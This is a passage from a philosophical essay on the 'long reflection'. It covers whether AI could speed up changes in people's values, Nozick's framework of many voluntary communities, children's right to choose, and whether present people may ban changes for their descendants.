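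### Whether AI could do the reflecting

In 2018, proposals for the long reflection assumed it would take thousands of years or more. Torges says some people in the field now take seriously the idea that it might last weeks or months, because advanced AI could do so much thinking in that time. He believes this confuses learning with "becoming", his word for changing what one values.

AI could greatly speed up learning. But if an AI simulated a man many times and told him that he would give up his wish for revenge if he became a more complete person, he would still want revenge. Like Joe with galaxy Joe's advice, he would have to decide for himself whether to go through the change. Torges thinks that people can change their values only through experience and practice, at the pace of a human life, and that AI could at best help as a friend or a teacher does.

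An AI might avoid this by predicting what the man will actually decide. The prediction is accurate only if it remains true after he hears it. Torges argues that the AI then either tells him what he would have done anyway or causes the decision it predicts, in which case it has decided for him.

The argument is strongest if people cannot discover values the way they discover facts. Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of moral truths, if there are any, but he doubts that hearing them would be enough to move people. If he is right, people could not reflect quickly and still make the reflection genuinely their own, so those who wanted it to be their own would have to accept some of the downsides of delay.

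Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how people could begin a period of reflection without first designing a 10,000-year regime. MacAskill observes that a short period of entrenched power could turn into a long one. A world government secure for ten years might use them to make itself secure for a hundred. He suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one in the same way. People might agree to postpone irreversible decisions for five years, and spend part of that time working out whether and how to continue. But Hanson's worry remains, since repeated short extensions could also go on for ever.

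*The Long (Self-)Correction* is less optimistic about the people doing the reflecting. It argues that humans are not yet fit to build very powerful technology, because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. If this is right, a pause would help only if people spent it improving their judgement, and they would have to recognise an improvement while their judgement was still poor.

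### Many societies at once

Humanity may not have to choose one future. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a framework in which people can set up whatever communities they like, but cannot force anyone to join or stay. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

Robert Nozick starts from a thought experiment in which you can create any world you can imagine, and so can everyone in it. If you imagine a world where everybody serves you, the others will leave for worlds of their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a lasting alternative they would prefer. Real communities can only approximate this, because moving is difficult and people cannot create neighbours at will. Nozick's framework would let each community be as strict as its members accept. One could ban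 private property and another could require daily prayer, but neither could impose its rules on the whole world.

An alien society could then exist beside familiar ones. Joe could live among the happy puppies while others built galaxy Joe's machines elsewhere, and neither would need to approve of the other's choice. Charbel Raphael, commenting on MacAskill's proposal, similarly recommends many small "mini-topias" alongside a viatopia, so that people could try different visions locally. If a mini-topia failed, most of humanity would be unaffected.

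Nozick expects people to abandon bad communities and join better ones, but the right to leave protects only those who can use it. Someone may have no money, speak no other language or be unable to take their children. They also need somewhere to go, and Nozick's framework lets communities turn newcomers away. Life in a very strange society could also change someone's mind so much that they could not live happily in an ordinary town, even if they were free to return. This might happen after a century of conversation in a language that unenhanced people could not follow. Almost nobody would leave a society that gave its members Carlsmith's bliss machine, so their staying would not show that the society was good.

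Children do not choose their community. Nozick admits this is a hard problem. He thinks children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, though their parents may think it important that they do not. The US Supreme Court faced a mild version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part because the court had not considered what most of the children wanted.

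Asking children what they want to become works for fourteen-year-olds but not for babies. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. An AI that worked only from the baby's own mind might turn it into a "super-infant", cleverer than any adult but nothing like one. He thinks this would be a disaster, though he can imagine a later civilisation asking what was wrong with it. He considers requiring every immature mind to reach something like adulthood before it decides what to become. Future adults would still be free to choose strange lives, but somebody would first have to define adulthood for beings very unlike us.

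A framework also needs rules that apply to everyone. Some authority has to protect people who want to leave and settle disputes between communities. It must also decide who counts as a person with a right to leave, which could include chimpanzees or digital minds. For this reason, Yudkowsky refuses to start from a system of separate individual wishes. People who begin with collective decisions can later agree to divide the world into private domains, but he thinks that if they begin with private domains, they may have no way to revise their shared rules, and any mistake would then be permanent.

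Someone who cares only about their own community can accept all this, but being allowed to live elsewhere will not satisfy people who care about the whole world, like those in Tomasik's examples.

### Refusing for oneself and for later people

A person who doesn't want a vastly larger mind can refuse one without having to show that it would be bad. It is their own life, and nobody else is entitled to force them to change, even if they would have loved the result. They can only refuse in practice if they have somewhere to go on living as they are, which is a good reason to want several societies.

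Refusing on behalf of later people needs a better justification than refusing for oneself. A woman who finds enlargement repellent may decline it for that reason alone, but her repulsion does not entitle her to forbid it to her great-grandchildren, who may grow up wanting it. She would have better grounds for forbidding it if the change would make some of them suffer, if somebody intended to manipulate them into accepting it, or if they could never undo it.

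People today cannot leave everything to their descendants, because whatever they do will affect who is born and what those people value. If they permit an irreversible change, later people may be unable to restore what it destroyed, whereas postponing it lets later people go ahead as long as the ban can still be lifted. A temporary ban that each generation must renew is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one.

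Yudkowsky thinks humanity might nevertheless want a few permanent prohibitions. He guesses that the system to replace his initial one will include a bill of rights that binds every later system, even if people change their minds. Present people would be controlling an unimaginably distant future because they would rather destroy themselves than let certain things happen. A permanent ban on torturing innocent minds is the easiest to defend, since the victims would have reason to want it whatever else they valued. If people living posthuman lives were glad to have them and had harmed nobody, a ban on such lives would need a justification other than protecting victims.
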